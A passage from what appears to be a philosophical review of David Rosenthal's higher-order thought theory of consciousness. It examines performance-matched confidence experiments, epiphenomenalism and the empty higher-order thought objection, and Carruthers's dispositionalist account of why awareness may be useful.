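The losses affect the step from those premises to the conclusion that being conscious adds *little*. Rosenthal used the car experiment to argue that people reason as well or better when they are not aware of doing so. Without it, he has to rely on the everyday impression that consciously checking one's reasoning is slow and awkward. That impression may be accurate, but slow checking can still catch mistakes. His only remaining reply to Rolls, about conflicting beliefs, does not cover every mistake.

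## Experiments that hold performance fixed while confidence varies

People who consciously see the word in Jacoby's task also perceive it more strongly than people who are shown it masked, so their success does not show whether awareness helped them. Most comparisons between seen and unseen stimuli have this problem. To make people miss a stimulus, experimenters usually have to show it more briefly, make it fainter or follow it with a mask, and each of these also leaves the brain with less information. If people then perform better with the stimuli they saw, the extra information may be the reason.

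Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, give the example of two friends driving on a dark road. The passenger shouts a warning about a branch the driver hasn't noticed, and he swerves just in time. She is conscious of the branch, but she could probably also say where it was and that it wasn't a snake. Their paper is about brain scans, where researchers can mistake the activity behind good perception for the activity behind conscious perception. Claims about the function of consciousness can go wrong in the same way. As with the two drivers at the red light, the fair comparison is between the passenger and someone who perceives the branch equally well but is less aware of seeing it.

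Blindsight patients come fairly close to this, but they are rare. With healthy people, researchers have settled for a smaller difference. They look for two kinds of stimulus that people identify equally well but that differ in how sure people feel or how often they say they saw anything.

### How confidence can differ when performance does not

The percentage of correct answers is an imperfect measure of how well people identify something, because it also depends on their habits of answering. Psychologists therefore often use d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose someone has to say whether a striped patch tilts left or right. If "left" is the right answer and she gives it, that is a hit, and if she says "left" to a patch that tilts right, that is a false alarm. Then

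d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Someone more inclined to answer "left" might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Her d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5), which is also 2. She can tell the tilts apart just as well, although she gets 81% of answers right overall rather than 84%.

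A second number, the criterion, measures how readily each person says "left", with lower values meaning more readily. It equals −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], which is 0 for the first person and −0.5 for the second.

A simple model shows how confidence can vary while d′ stays the same. Each patch produces a response in the visual system, which is usually negative for left and positive for right. With faint stripes in faint noise, the response averages −1 or +1 and has a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation is d′, so d′ is 2. Doubling the contrast of both the stripes and the noise changes the averages to −2 and +2 and the standard deviation to 2, so d′ is 4 ÷ 2, which is still 2. If the person answers according to whether the response is negative or positive, she will be correct 84% of the time with either patch. But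 if she says she is sure whenever the response is more than 2 away from zero, she will be sure about 16% of the time with the faint patch and about 52% of the time with the strong one.

Matching performance can also hide a benefit of awareness. If awareness helps people tell left from right, adjusting the stimuli until they do this equally well across conditions cancels out that benefit. The method can therefore reveal benefits only in a further task with the same stimuli.

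### Squares and diamonds

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, matched performance by changing the timing of a mask. They flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted closely around it. People said which shape it was and then whether they had seen it or guessed. As the mask comes later, people first get worse at identifying the shape and then better again, so an early mask and a late one can produce the same accuracy. People were about equally accurate when the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but they said they had guessed more often with the earlier mask. Lau and Passingham called this "relative blindsight".

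In Lau and Passingham's experiment, the number of trials on which people said they had seen the shape differed by only about 10% between conditions, according to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015). Lau and Passingham used this difference to look for brain activity associated with awareness, and found it in part of the prefrontal cortex. They did not test whether people could do anything more with the shapes they reported seeing.

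Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, obtained the same result with 30 students but doubted that it reflected a difference in awareness. When the mask comes early, people see the shape and the mask as a single image, with four small black triangles in the gaps between them. People can tell from the triangles whether the shape was a square or a diamond without seeing the shape itself. When the mask comes late, they see the shape. Jannati and Di Lollo then gave 22 other students a task with only one clue, the position of a missing dot. At delays that produced equal accuracy, these students also reported seeing the target about equally often.

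Balsdon and Azzopardi (2015), in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, attributed the effect to people's reporting habits. In their experiment, it disappeared when they changed how sure a person had to be for an answer to count as "seen". Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, replied that an extreme cut-off can hide a real difference. For example, if everyone over 50 pounds counts as overweight, Americans will appear no heavier than people in Hong Kong. This is a good reply to that finding, but Balsdon and Azzopardi also found no effect when they measured both performance and awareness in ways that response habits could not influence. Peters and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should not automatically discard effects that depend on a person's cut-off, because many real effects do.

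Lau's laboratory has since repeated the original finding with stimuli that, according to Peters and colleagues, make people less likely to rely on different clues. One of these studies, *The signal processing architecture underlying subjective reports of sensory awareness* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2016), compared several models of how people might reach their two answers and found that hierarchical ones fitted best. But Peters and colleagues also say that the laboratory has stopped using this kind of masking, mainly because the effect is small, and that better methods probably exist.

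### Pressing a key or holding back

One of those methods comes from *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?* (Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau, 2015). The method relies on an earlier finding that people's confidence depends mostly on the evidence *for* the answer they choose, while their accuracy also depends on the evidence against it. In the first experiment, 24 students saw left-tilting and right-tilting stripes on top of each other, mixed with noise, and had to say which tilt was stronger. The weaker stripes had 35% of the contrast of the stronger ones in the low-evidence version and 70% in the high-evidence version. That change alone would have made the high-evidence version harder, so the researchers also made its stronger stripes stand out more from the noise. They adjusted both versions for each student to produce about 84% correct answers, then added a more difficult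 variant of each.

The students told the tilts apart about equally well in both versions, but their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, averaged 2.42 for the high-evidence patches and 2.17 for the low-evidence ones.

The same patches then served as signals. One tilt meant the student should press a key as quickly as possible, and the other meant she should not press it. Koizumi and colleagues found no reliable improvement in d′, and no reliable difference in speed, when students felt surer about the patches. One might have expected them to do better, because several theories hold that consciousness is important for this kind of control. The students did do better with easy patches than with difficult ones, so the task was at least sensitive to how well they perceived the signals.

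The only effect was that the students' criterion was lower for the high-evidence patches, so they were readier to press the key whether or not they should have. This fits Rosenthal's distinction between having effects and having a function. Being readier to act helps a lookout who must not miss a ship, but it is a disadvantage for someone who must not set off a false alarm. It is also unclear whether confidence caused the effect, because the high-evidence patches contained stronger stripes, which might make people readier to press the key however sure they feel.

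Koizumi and colleagues repeated the experiment with moving dots and 19 students. This time the high-evidence version also improved d′, so they left out the five students with the largest improvement. For the remaining 14, confidence averaged 2.44 and 2.40 in the two versions. Such a small difference would be unlikely to reveal a benefit even if confidence were quite useful. The shift in criterion appeared among all 19 students but not among these 14.

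Two further experiments tested how well people prepare for a task. Students learned from the tilt of a striped patch, or the direction of moving dots, whether they were about to judge a letter as a vowel or consonant, or a number as odd or even. High-evidence cues did not make their answers faster overall. With the striped patches, students answered faster after a high-evidence cue if the letter or number came 400 milliseconds later, but more slowly if it came after 800 milliseconds. This pattern did not appear with the dots.

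These two experiments are weaker tests than they look. The students saw either a letter or a number, so they could tell what to do without using the cue. They seem to have done this, because in the experiment with stripes they got only about 4% of the answers wrong but misjudged the tilt much more often. The difficulty of the cue also had no reliable effect on their speed. If perceiving the cue better did not measurably help them, we can learn very little from the finding that confidence did not help either.

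In all four experiments, students rated their confidence only in separate blocks where they just identified the stimuli. Koizumi and colleagues left the ratings out of the other tasks because they would have slowed people down. They admit that students may not have felt the same difference in confidence while trying to respond quickly, though they think the shift in criterion suggests that some of that difference remained.

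### Remembering a tilt for seven seconds

Global workspace theorists often link consciousness to working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while someone uses it. Earlier experimenters had found that people could remember some stimuli they claimed not to have seen. Critics replied that these people might have seen the stimuli faintly and been reluctant to say so. Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy*, tried to avoid this objection by comparing degrees of confidence, so no stimulus had to be wholly unseen.

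In one experiment, 15 people viewed striped patches in noise, in two versions. The weaker version halved the contrast of both the stripes and the noise. People were more confident in their answers with the stronger version and gave them about 30 milliseconds faster, but they were not reliably more accurate. They then had to remember the tilt of one or three patches for seven seconds and compare it with a patch that was easy to see.

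With one patch to remember, d′ was 1.32 for the stronger version and 1.33 for the weaker. Samaha and colleagues calculated that this result was about ten times as probable if confidence makes no difference as if it helps by roughly the amount they had specified. With three patches, the result was only about twice as probable if confidence makes no difference, which is weak evidence. They had also based the number of participants on what they needed to detect a difference in confidence, not in memory.

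A more serious difficulty is that the difference in confidence did not reliably carry over to the memory task. When people rated their confidence in their answers about one remembered patch, the averages were 2.67 and 2.62. Samaha and colleagues suspect that people judge their memories differently from their perceptions, so participants may still have been more confident in what they saw when the patches were stronger. But nobody measured confidence in perception during the memory task, and if the difference had disappeared, the experiment did not test what it was meant to test.

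The task may also have been too simple. A patch could tilt in only two ways, so someone could decide that it tilted left and spend seven seconds remembering the word "left". She would then be remembering her decision, which might be just as clear to her whether or not she had been sure of it. Samaha and colleagues accept that people may have consciously remembered an initial decision or guess. They also suggest that confidence might help when people have to rearrange what they remember, not just hold on to it, for example by putting letters into alphabetical order.

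### Changing confidence without changing the stimulus

These experiments made people surer by changing the patches or dots they saw. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, instead trained people to change their brain activity, leaving the stimuli unchanged. In a brain scanner, participants first judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence, while a computer learned to distinguish the patterns of activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex that went with high and low ratings.

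Ten of the 17 participants went on to the training. At the end of each trial they saw a disc, and they earned more money the larger it was. They tried to enlarge it by changing their brain activity in any way they could. On two days the disc grew when their activity resembled the pattern for high confidence, and on two other days it grew when their activity resembled the pattern for low confidence. The two trainings were at least a week apart. Nobody told the participants what made the disc grow, and afterwards they could not guess which training they had received first.

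Confidence rose after the high-confidence training in nine of the ten participants and fell after the low-confidence training in seven. That makes 16 of 20 changes in the intended direction, which would be unlikely by chance. Cortese and colleagues estimate that high-confidence training in the first week raised confidence ratings by about 20%, though training in the second week had much less effect. Participants' accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

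So people can become surer of what they perceive without perceiving it any better. This makes it more plausible that confidence depends on a process that comes after perception, as a higher-order theorist might expect. But Cortese and colleagues only tested how well people judged the dots, and did not include a further task in which being surer might have helped or harmed them.

The results do show a hint of harm. Confidence rose mainly on trials where people answered incorrectly, and after the high-confidence training their ratings were a poorer guide to whether they were right. People who are more confident in their wrong answers would be less likely to check them. If misplaced confidence can be harmful, that may be because people normally use their confidence.

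### What people do when they are unsure

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, tested one such use of confidence, in deciding whether to seek more information. They varied whether the evidence for a perceptual decision was weak or inconsistent. This is like comparing ten mildly favourable reviews of a product with ten that are mostly enthusiastic but include a few terrible ones. A shopper might choose correctly equally often in both cases but feel less sure after the mixed reviews. The 20 participants were less confident when the evidence was inconsistent, even when they were equally accurate, and were more likely to ask for further information before deciding. The results were the same in a preregistered second experiment with 50 people.

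In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, a later study of the brain activity involved, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) describe seeking information when unsure as adaptive because it can improve the decision. This could plausibly be a stable benefit. For example, a driver can look again if he is unsure whether he saw a red light, and skip the second look if he is sure.

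Carlebach and Yeung, in *Subjective confidence acts as an internal cost-benefit factor when choosing between tasks*, found that confidence also affects which tasks people choose. Their participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Before each trial they picked one of two coloured circles, and the judgement was equally difficult whichever they picked. The dots stayed on the screen for half a second after each answer. In one experiment, these later dots supported the right answer more strongly when participants had picked one colour than when they had picked the other. Across five experiments, people tended to pick the colour that left them more confident, even in an experiment where they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

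These experiments show that confidence, or something closely connected with it, influences what people do. They don't directly show that this benefits people, because the researchers designed the tasks so that people were no more accurate when they felt surer. People who asked for more information after inconsistent evidence were no more likely to have been wrong without it, and those who preferred the more reassuring colour did not get an easier task. Outside the laboratory, people are usually right more often when they feel sure, so the same habits should generally help them.

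This also limits what one can conclude from the experiments by Koizumi, Samaha and their colleagues. Confidence is useful largely because it indicates how far people can trust their own judgement. When an experimenter matches accuracy, the difference in confidence between the two kinds of stimulus no longer indicates a difference in accuracy. Similarly, changing a fuel gauge's reading without adding petrol would not make the car run better, but drivers still need the gauge to decide when to fill up. The experiments with key presses and remembered tilts tested whether people did better at those tasks when they were more confident. They did not give people a choice in which knowing how well they had perceived something would help.

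### Whether confidence is a measure of awareness

Both sets of experiments bear on Rosenthal's claim only if being surer of an answer goes with being more aware of seeing. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco defend confidence as a measure of awareness. They say that confidence ratings often rise and fall with people's reports of how clearly they saw something, and that someone who sees a stimulus clearly should usually feel surer about what it was. They add that people may find a question about their confidence easier to understand than one about the nature of their experience. They also mention that Rosenthal published a dissenting view in 2019.

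A higher-order theorist might reasonably disagree. Rosenthal's theory concerns whether a person thinks that she is seeing something, whereas a confidence rating measures how likely she thinks it is that her *answer* was right. In Carlebach and Yeung's task, people could presumably see the white dots well and still have no idea which box held more of them. There is no reason to think that this uncertainty made them less aware of seeing the dots. The inconsistent evidence in Desender, Boldt and Yeung's experiment may likewise have made people doubt their conclusion without making anything harder to see.

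The patches that Koizumi, Samaha and their colleagues used are better suited to measuring awareness because the low-confidence patches contained fainter stripes. Even so, people may form their ratings only after they have perceived the stimulus. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, a 2024 review, mentions this as one possible reason why people can identify things they do not report seeing. If so, two people might have the same visual experience and give different ratings because they assess it differently.

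Rosenthal can't easily use this doubt against only one set of experiments. If confidence measures awareness well enough, the results on key presses and memory give his claim modest support, but he has to explain why less confident people sensibly look for more information. If it doesn't, he no longer has to explain that, but he loses the support too. His best option may be to accept the measure for faint stripes and reject it for dots in boxes and inconsistent evidence. He would then have to show that people were equally aware of what they saw in the tasks where he rejects it.

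He could also say that people can act on uncertainty without being aware of their perceptions. A brain process might register that the evidence for "left" is weak and prompt the person to look again, without representing *her* as seeing anything. He gave the same reply about monitoring desires. Desender, Boldt and Yeung's results do not rule it out, because people who were less confident also had a different kind of evidence, which might have lowered their confidence and, independently, made them look for more.

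### Degrees of awareness and equal scores

People in these experiments were probably conscious, to some degree, of most of the low-confidence stimuli. In the first experiment by Koizumi and colleagues, average confidence in the two conditions differed by a quarter of a point on a scale that spans three points. If the benefit comes from being aware of a perception *at all*, comparing moderate confidence with slightly higher confidence could easily miss it.

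Comparing some awareness with none, the obvious alternative, has become harder to do convincingly. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) describes studies in which apparently unconscious perception disappeared when people could report a weak experience instead of having to choose between "seen" and "not seen". The review does not rule out unconscious perception, but it gives researchers a reason to keep comparing degrees of awareness and to look for differences larger than a quarter of a point.

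Equal scores do not guarantee equal processing either. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025), 30 people tried to detect an illusory triangle that was either followed by a mask or shown so soon after another target that their attention was still occupied. The experimenters adjusted the mask until people did equally well in both conditions, but the two kinds of difficulty still involved different mechanisms in the brain. People can tell stimuli apart equally well, as a matched d′ shows, and still have different information about them, as Jannati and Di Lollo suspected of the squares and diamonds. If a future experiment of this kind finds that people do better with the stimuli they are surer about, its designers will have to show that the benefit does not come from such a difference.

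All of these experiments concern perception, so they do not test Rosenthal's 2008 argument about thoughts and desires. None of them varied how aware people were of a belief or desire, and it is hard to say what would replace d′ as the measure of performance in an experiment that did. An experimenter can count how often people correctly identify a tilt, but a wish to go home has no correct answer to score it against.

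## The dispute over epiphenomenalism since 2011

Someone who accepts that awareness brings few benefits may suspect that it does nothing at all, a view called epiphenomenalism. In medicine, an epiphenomenon is a symptom that accompanies a disease without affecting its course. William James adapted the term in 1890 for views of consciousness like Thomas Huxley's. Rosenthal denies that his own view is epiphenomenalist. He accepts that awareness has effects, but thinks they are too small, varied or neutral in value to give it a function.

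Rosenthal's theory may still imply epiphenomenalism even though he denies it. Whether it does depends on what has the effects, according to the theory.

### The headache and the thought about it

Suppose a woman is aware of having a headache. The headache is the first-order state. It makes her irritable and makes her avoid loud music, and on Rosenthal's view it would do much the same if she were unaware of it. Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, adds that sensations that aren't conscious influence how people respond to later stimuli and how quickly. He thinks they probably also contribute to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to process the word for a colour when its letters are in a different colour. Since first-order states have these effects, the charge of epiphenomenalism must be about something else.

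The woman's thought that she has a headache is a separate state with its own effects. It may lead her to tell a colleague or to wonder whether she is getting ill. The thought is presumably also physical. In 2008 Rosenthal suggested exploring whether higher-order thoughts are the prefrontal activity that Lau and Passingham had linked to awareness. Prefrontal activity can affect the rest of the brain, as activity elsewhere can.

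Her headache is also the *object* of her thought, but this seems to add nothing to what the headache can do, which was Dretske's complaint. Rosenthal agrees with Dretske on this point. In a 2005 passage that the philosopher Jacob Berger quotes in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, Rosenthal writes that higher-order thoughts "don't induce any changes whatever in those targets".

A fact of this kind can still help to explain what happens. Putting a man's face on a police poster does not make him stronger or faster, but it explains why a shopkeeper who sees him calls the police. The shopkeeper's belief that the man is wanted causes the call. In the same way, the fact that the woman's headache is conscious can explain why she mentions it, although her thought about the headache causes her to speak.

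### What causes someone to say that it hurts

Epiphenomenalism is usually a dualist view. Dualists who accept it hold that experience is not physical, and that brain processes produce experience but are not affected by it. Huxley compared experience to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which does nothing to drive the engine.

Most awkwardly, the dualist has to hold that when the woman says "My head hurts", the hurting played no part in causing her to say it. On this view, events in her brain caused both the experience and the words, and she would have said the same thing if those events had somehow occurred without the experience. It is then hard to see how her remark could be good evidence of what she feels. The same problem affects anything an epiphenomenalist says or writes about consciousness.

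Rosenthal's theory does not have this consequence. He holds that a report of a mental state expresses a higher-order thought, and that this thought helps to cause the report. Without the thought that she has a headache, the woman would not report one. Normally, the headache also helps to cause the thought, so her report depends on both.

A critic could object that only the physical properties of the higher-order thought cause the report, and that its content has no effect. But this is a general problem about how content can have effects in a physical world. If it applies to higher-order thoughts, it also applies to beliefs and desires, so it gives no special reason to worry about consciousness.

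### A higher-order thought with nothing to be about

In 2011 Block published a short paper, *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct*, against what he called ambitious higher-order theories. The blog post *phenomenally hot*, about a seminar Block gave on the paper, explains the term. A modest theory tries to explain only state consciousness, and can allow that a sensation feels like something even when its owner is unaware of it. An ambitious theory, such as Rosenthal's, also tries to explain what experiences are like.

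The objection concerns someone who has a higher-order thought that she is seeing red when she is in no visual state at all. Weisberg and Rosenthal call this the "empty" case. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What it is like for a person depends on how her higher-order thought represents her as being.
2. So for this person it is just like seeing red, and she is in a conscious state.
3. A conscious state is a state that the person is aware of being in.
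4. The only state she is aware of being in is a visual state, and it does not exist. (Her higher-order thought does exist, but she is not aware of having it.)
5. So she is in a conscious state, but none of her states is conscious.

Joseph Levine had raised a related problem in 2001. Suppose someone has a sensation of red but is aware of herself as having a sensation of green. If her experience is like seeing red, the higher-order state seems to contribute nothing to what it is like. If it is like seeing green, the sensation seems to contribute nothing. Rosenthal answers that it is like seeing green, and that the sensation can help determine what her experience is like only by causing a higher-order thought.

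Weisberg and Rosenthal's main reply to Block is that a conscious state need not exist. They compare the person in the empty case to Macbeth, who is in a sense aware of a dagger although no dagger is there. On their view, being in a conscious state consists in how one's mental life seems to one, and it seems to this person that she is seeing red. They admit that this is counterintuitive and suggest two reasons why. People do not notice their higher-order thoughts, so their awareness of their own mental states seems too direct to be mistaken. They also cannot check that awareness by other means, as someone might reach out to check whether a dagger is there.

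Berger makes the reply easier to accept by arguing that being conscious is a property of the *person*, the property of being aware of oneself as being in some state. The person in the empty case exists and has this property, so no property has to belong to a state that does not exist. He is answering the philosopher Jonah Wilberg, who proposed in 2010 that someone with an empty higher-order thought only seems to be in a conscious state. Berger objects that this person would sincerely report seeing red, and that both ordinary people and experimenters take such reports to show what someone consciously sees.

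Weisberg (2011) also replied to Block, who had accused him of abusing the notion of what an experience is like. Weisberg accepted the charge but argued that higher-order theories explain the sense of the phrase that matters. Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, was not persuaded. He asked how a higher-order theorist would have to understand the phrase to avoid the contradiction Block alleged and still show that people are aware of all their conscious states, and he concluded that ambitious higher-order theories fail.

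Berger's version seems to avoid the contradiction, because it rejects the assumption that one of the person's existing states must be conscious. It won't satisfy people who think an experience has its feel independently of any thought about it, but they already disagree with Rosenthal about what consciousness is.

On Berger's version, Rosenthal has to show that the higher-order thoughts do little good in order to show that consciousness adds little. It isn't enough that the headache works as it did before.

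One could also try to rule out the empty case. Weisberg and Rosenthal mention that the brain may be unable to form a higher-order thought without feedback from a first-order state. But they concede that this may miss the point, because one can still ask what the theory implies about such a case. Rosenthal also says that a theorist with independent reasons to think awareness is never mistaken could add that claim to the theory. He does not, because he thinks awareness is sometimes mistaken.

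### Failing to see a change

Rosenthal's most striking evidence for such mistakes comes from change blindness. In experiments published in 1996, John Grimes altered pictures while viewers' eyes were moving, and the viewers often missed large changes. In 2000 Diego Fernandez-Duque and Ian Thornton reported that people who had not noticed a change could still guess better than chance which of two items had changed. Other psychologists suspected that conscious strategies explained this success. Fernandez-Duque and Thornton replied in 2003 with further experiments, which Laloyaux and colleagues replicated in 2006. Rosenthal has since worked with Brian Odegaard and others on repeating and extending Grimes's experiments.

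A viewer may fail to notice when a jacket in a picture changes from blue to red. Rosenthal thinks that in such cases her visual system registers the red, though she may still be aware of herself as seeing blue. If he is right, her perception of red can guide her guess about what changed, while her higher-order thought leads her to say that the jacket is blue. This would count against epiphenomenalism, because an awareness with no effects could not make her give the wrong answer.

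But she may be aware of seeing a red jacket now and have failed to compare it with the blue one, as with Dretske's two pictures of spots. Her failure to notice the change therefore does not show that she still seems to see blue. To support Rosenthal's interpretation, an experimenter would have to find that people describe the *old* colour when asked what they are seeing at that moment, and rule out that they are only remembering it.

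Even then, the viewer would have a visual state that she misdescribes to herself. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* calls an inaccurate thought about a real first-order state "mild" misrepresentation. Rosenthal argues that being aware of a state that does not occur is just a special case of the same thing. He may be right, but evidence that people misdescribe their perceptions does not show that they can have the higher-order thought without any perception.

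Rosenthal's everyday examples are less convincing. Someone who glances at a crowd may be aware of seeing red shirts without being aware of any particular shade, although her visual states presumably represent particular shades. Rosenthal calls this misrepresentation, but a description can be vague without being false, as when someone truthfully calls a crimson shirt red. He also cites a 2008 finding by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner that a painful stimulus hurts more when people believe someone is inflicting it on purpose. He assumes that only people's awareness of the pain differs, but the belief could make the pain itself worse. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* mentions that other philosophers have also asked whether one can explain his examples without supposing that awareness is mistaken.

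### Perceiving as evidence

Higher-order thoughts might have effects and still contribute nothing to what people know about the world. Berger defended a claim of this kind in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role* (2020). He argued that a perception does not have to be conscious to give people evidence about the world, and that being conscious is not enough for it to do so. He concluded that if the higher-order thought theory is true, what it is like to have a perception is irrelevant to the evidence the perception provides.

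Comparing the tired driver with a driver who has an empty higher-order thought shows how this would follow. The tired driver's unnoticed perception depends on the light and makes him stop. The other driver thinks he is seeing a red light although he is in no visual state. To him it is just like seeing one, but nothing connects this impression with the road ahead. The evidence therefore seems to come from the perception and the feel from the higher-order thought.

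Many philosophers would say the second driver also has a reason to brake, because it seems to him that the light is red and he has no reason to doubt it. They think such impressions justify beliefs even when misleading. Berger's conclusion is more plausible if evidence requires a reliable connection with the world than if it only requires that things seem a certain way.

His claim also covers only evidence about the external world. Awareness may still help the courtroom witness know what she herself saw, or help people decide how far to rely on a perception, even if the perception provides all the evidence.

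Berger's argument does not lead to epiphenomenalism either. A mental state can cause a belief without justifying it, as often happens in wishful thinking. So a higher-order thought could influence what people believe even if it never justified a belief about the world.

### Taking an aspirin for a headache that isn't there

Before Block's paper, Raymont had asked what an empty higher-order thought would make someone do, in *From HOTs to Self-Representing States* (2005). Suppose a woman has no headache but has the higher-order thought that she has one. On Rosenthal's theory, it is for her just as if her head hurt, so one would expect her to take an aspirin. But she has no headache to make her take it. Rosenthal had said in a 2000 paper that any effects in such a case would come from the higher-order thought.

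Raymont finds this ad hoc. On this view, a headache usually produces the typical effects of headaches, but a mere thought about a headache produces them when there isn't one. He asks why the thought isn't itself a headache if it feels like one and leads people to look for medicine. He concludes that the awareness must belong to the headache itself, as a state that represents itself.

This does not refute Rosenthal, because different causes often have the same effect. For example, either smoke or the test button can set off a fire alarm. But Raymont's example raises another difficulty for Rosenthal, about function.

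If the higher-order thought cannot make the woman take an aspirin, she could feel as though she had a splitting headache and do little more than mention it. That is very hard to believe, and it would be close to what people fear from epiphenomenalism.

If the thought *can* make her take an aspirin, it should also be able to when she really has a headache. On Rosenthal's account, thoughts have their effects because of their content, and this thought has the same content in both cases. So awareness of a headache would ordinarily help people to treat it, and may even be the main reason they do. An unnoticed headache might well make someone turn the radio down, but people usually take aspirin because they think they have something to cure.

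Rosenthal could reply that the woman might infer from her bad mood that she has a headache, without the headache becoming conscious. But she would then probably reach the medicine cabinet much later, if at all. A better reply is that, on his view, a creature in unconscious pain still strongly wants the pain to stop. This desire, together with her belief that aspirin stops headaches, might make her take aspirin without being aware of the headache. This is possible, but the reply needs evidence that people deliberately treat pains they are unaware of having.

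One of Rosenthal's own examples suggests that awareness of pain can make a considerable difference. Some dental patients think they are in pain during drilling even though the anaesthetic, or the absence of a nerve, makes pain impossible. After learning that they are probably feeling only vibration and fear, they experience it that way when the drilling resumes, although they still remember the earlier sensation as pain. During the first drilling, such a patient would presumably tell the dentist to stop. Fear alone might make the patient flinch, but if Rosenthal is right that there was no pain, the words "That hurts" expressed a mistaken higher-order thought.

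The complaint in this example only delays a treatment the patient needs, but it would be useful if the anaesthetic really had worn off. People who can say that they are in pain, and where, can get help from others who could not otherwise have known. This looks like a regular and sizeable benefit, and on Rosenthal's theory the report depends on a higher-order thought. Crying out or holding one's jaw may get some of the same help without such a thought, though a dentist can more easily treat a patient who can say which tooth hurts and when the pain started.

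The example does not refute the 2008 argument, which leaves out sensations, but Rosenthal will find it harder to extend the argument to pain. It also shows why his answer to the charge of epiphenomenalism makes his claim about function harder to defend. To rebut the charge, he uses higher-order thoughts to explain what people report, and what they do when a first-order state is missing. The more these thoughts explain, the less plausible it is that they are rarely useful.

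### Which version is epiphenomenalist

On Wilberg's version of the theory, being conscious is a property that a first-order state gets when the person has a roughly accurate higher-order thought about it. This property gives the state no new powers, so one could fairly call the property epiphenomenal. The charge is not very serious, though, because the higher-order thought still has effects. For example, someone who says that her head hurts says so partly because she is aware that it does.

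This charge applies less to Rosenthal's own version. He says that, strictly speaking, being conscious is not a relational property of the first-order state. A person's higher-order thought makes her conscious of being in pain, and that thought can have effects.

A narrower charge does apply to Rosenthal, which is that how an experience feels to someone may explain what she says about it but much less of what the first-order state makes her do. If she burns her hand on a hot pan, Rosenthal would say that the pain makes her pull away, and that it has its painful quality whether or not she is aware of it. What the burn is *like* for her depends on her higher-order thought, which may come too late or do nothing to move the hand. Most people assume instead that they pull away because of how the burn feels. Rosenthal's position falls short of epiphenomenalism, and it may well be true of quick withdrawal,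 since people often notice the pain only after they have moved. It is much less plausible for sustained behavior, such as spending an afternoon looking for a dentist because of a toothache.

The philosopher Richard Brown's related theory avoids even the narrower charge for the higher-order state. As Weisberg and Rosenthal describe it, Brown holds that the higher-order state is the one that feels like something, even though the person is unaware of being in it. The feel of an experience then belongs to a state that exists in the empty case and can have effects there. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on this theory, there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Brown can reply that this is what people have been calling the feel of pain, but he would still have to find out what the higher-order state does for the person who has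 it.

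## Jobs that other higher-order theorists give to consciousness, 2000 to 2026

Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, compare theories by the function each gives to consciousness. Brown's theory leaves this open, since the function is whatever the right kind of higher-order representation turns out to do. For higher-order thought theories like Rosenthal's, they write only that the theory assumes little. But they also list a theory on which consciousness helps people control their behaviour and learn in new situations, and Lau's theory, on which it helps people form justified beliefs. They count all of these as higher-order theories, so a theorist can accept the transitivity principle and still think that consciousness is useful.

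### Telling how things are from how they seem

In *The evolution of consciousness* (2000), Carruthers used the example of a man who lives in the desert to show why people benefit from distinguishing how things are from how they seem. The man sees an oasis in the distance. Mirages have fooled him before, so he wonders whether the oasis only seems to be there, and thinks about the area and the weather before he sets off. People who make this distinction can learn when not to trust their eyes, and they can deceive others by controlling how things look to them.

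The man needs thoughts about his own seeing to draw this distinction. Carruthers holds that the man's seeing can be conscious before he has any such thoughts, as long as it is available to a system that could produce them. In Carruthers's evolutionary account, the senses first came to supply an integrated picture of the surroundings to the systems that form beliefs and make plans. Later, our ancestors evolved a mind-reading system for working out what others see, think and want. This system drew on the same perceptions because it needed sight and hearing to interpret people's gestures and speech. It could then apply its concepts to the perceptions themselves, so someone who could already recognise red could now easily recognise that something *looked* red.

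In *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, Carruthers argues that an experience can feel different because of a thought that nobody is having, since what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. When a two-year-old thinks that her mother sees the dog, she may mean only that her mother is in visual contact with it. At four, she understands that her mother may see some aspects of the dog and not others, so her thought means more, even when she draws no conclusions from it. In the same way, once the mind-reading system can use a perception of red, that perception represents both red and *seeming* red. Carruthers thinks this second content gives the experience its feel.

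If he is right, Dretske was wrong that being conscious adds nothing to what a state can do. The second content can lead someone to think "What an interesting experience!", which the perception could not have done without a mind-reading system. This new power can belong to the perception even though it depends on the system. Similarly, a key can open one more door after a locksmith fits that door with a matching lock, although the key has not changed.

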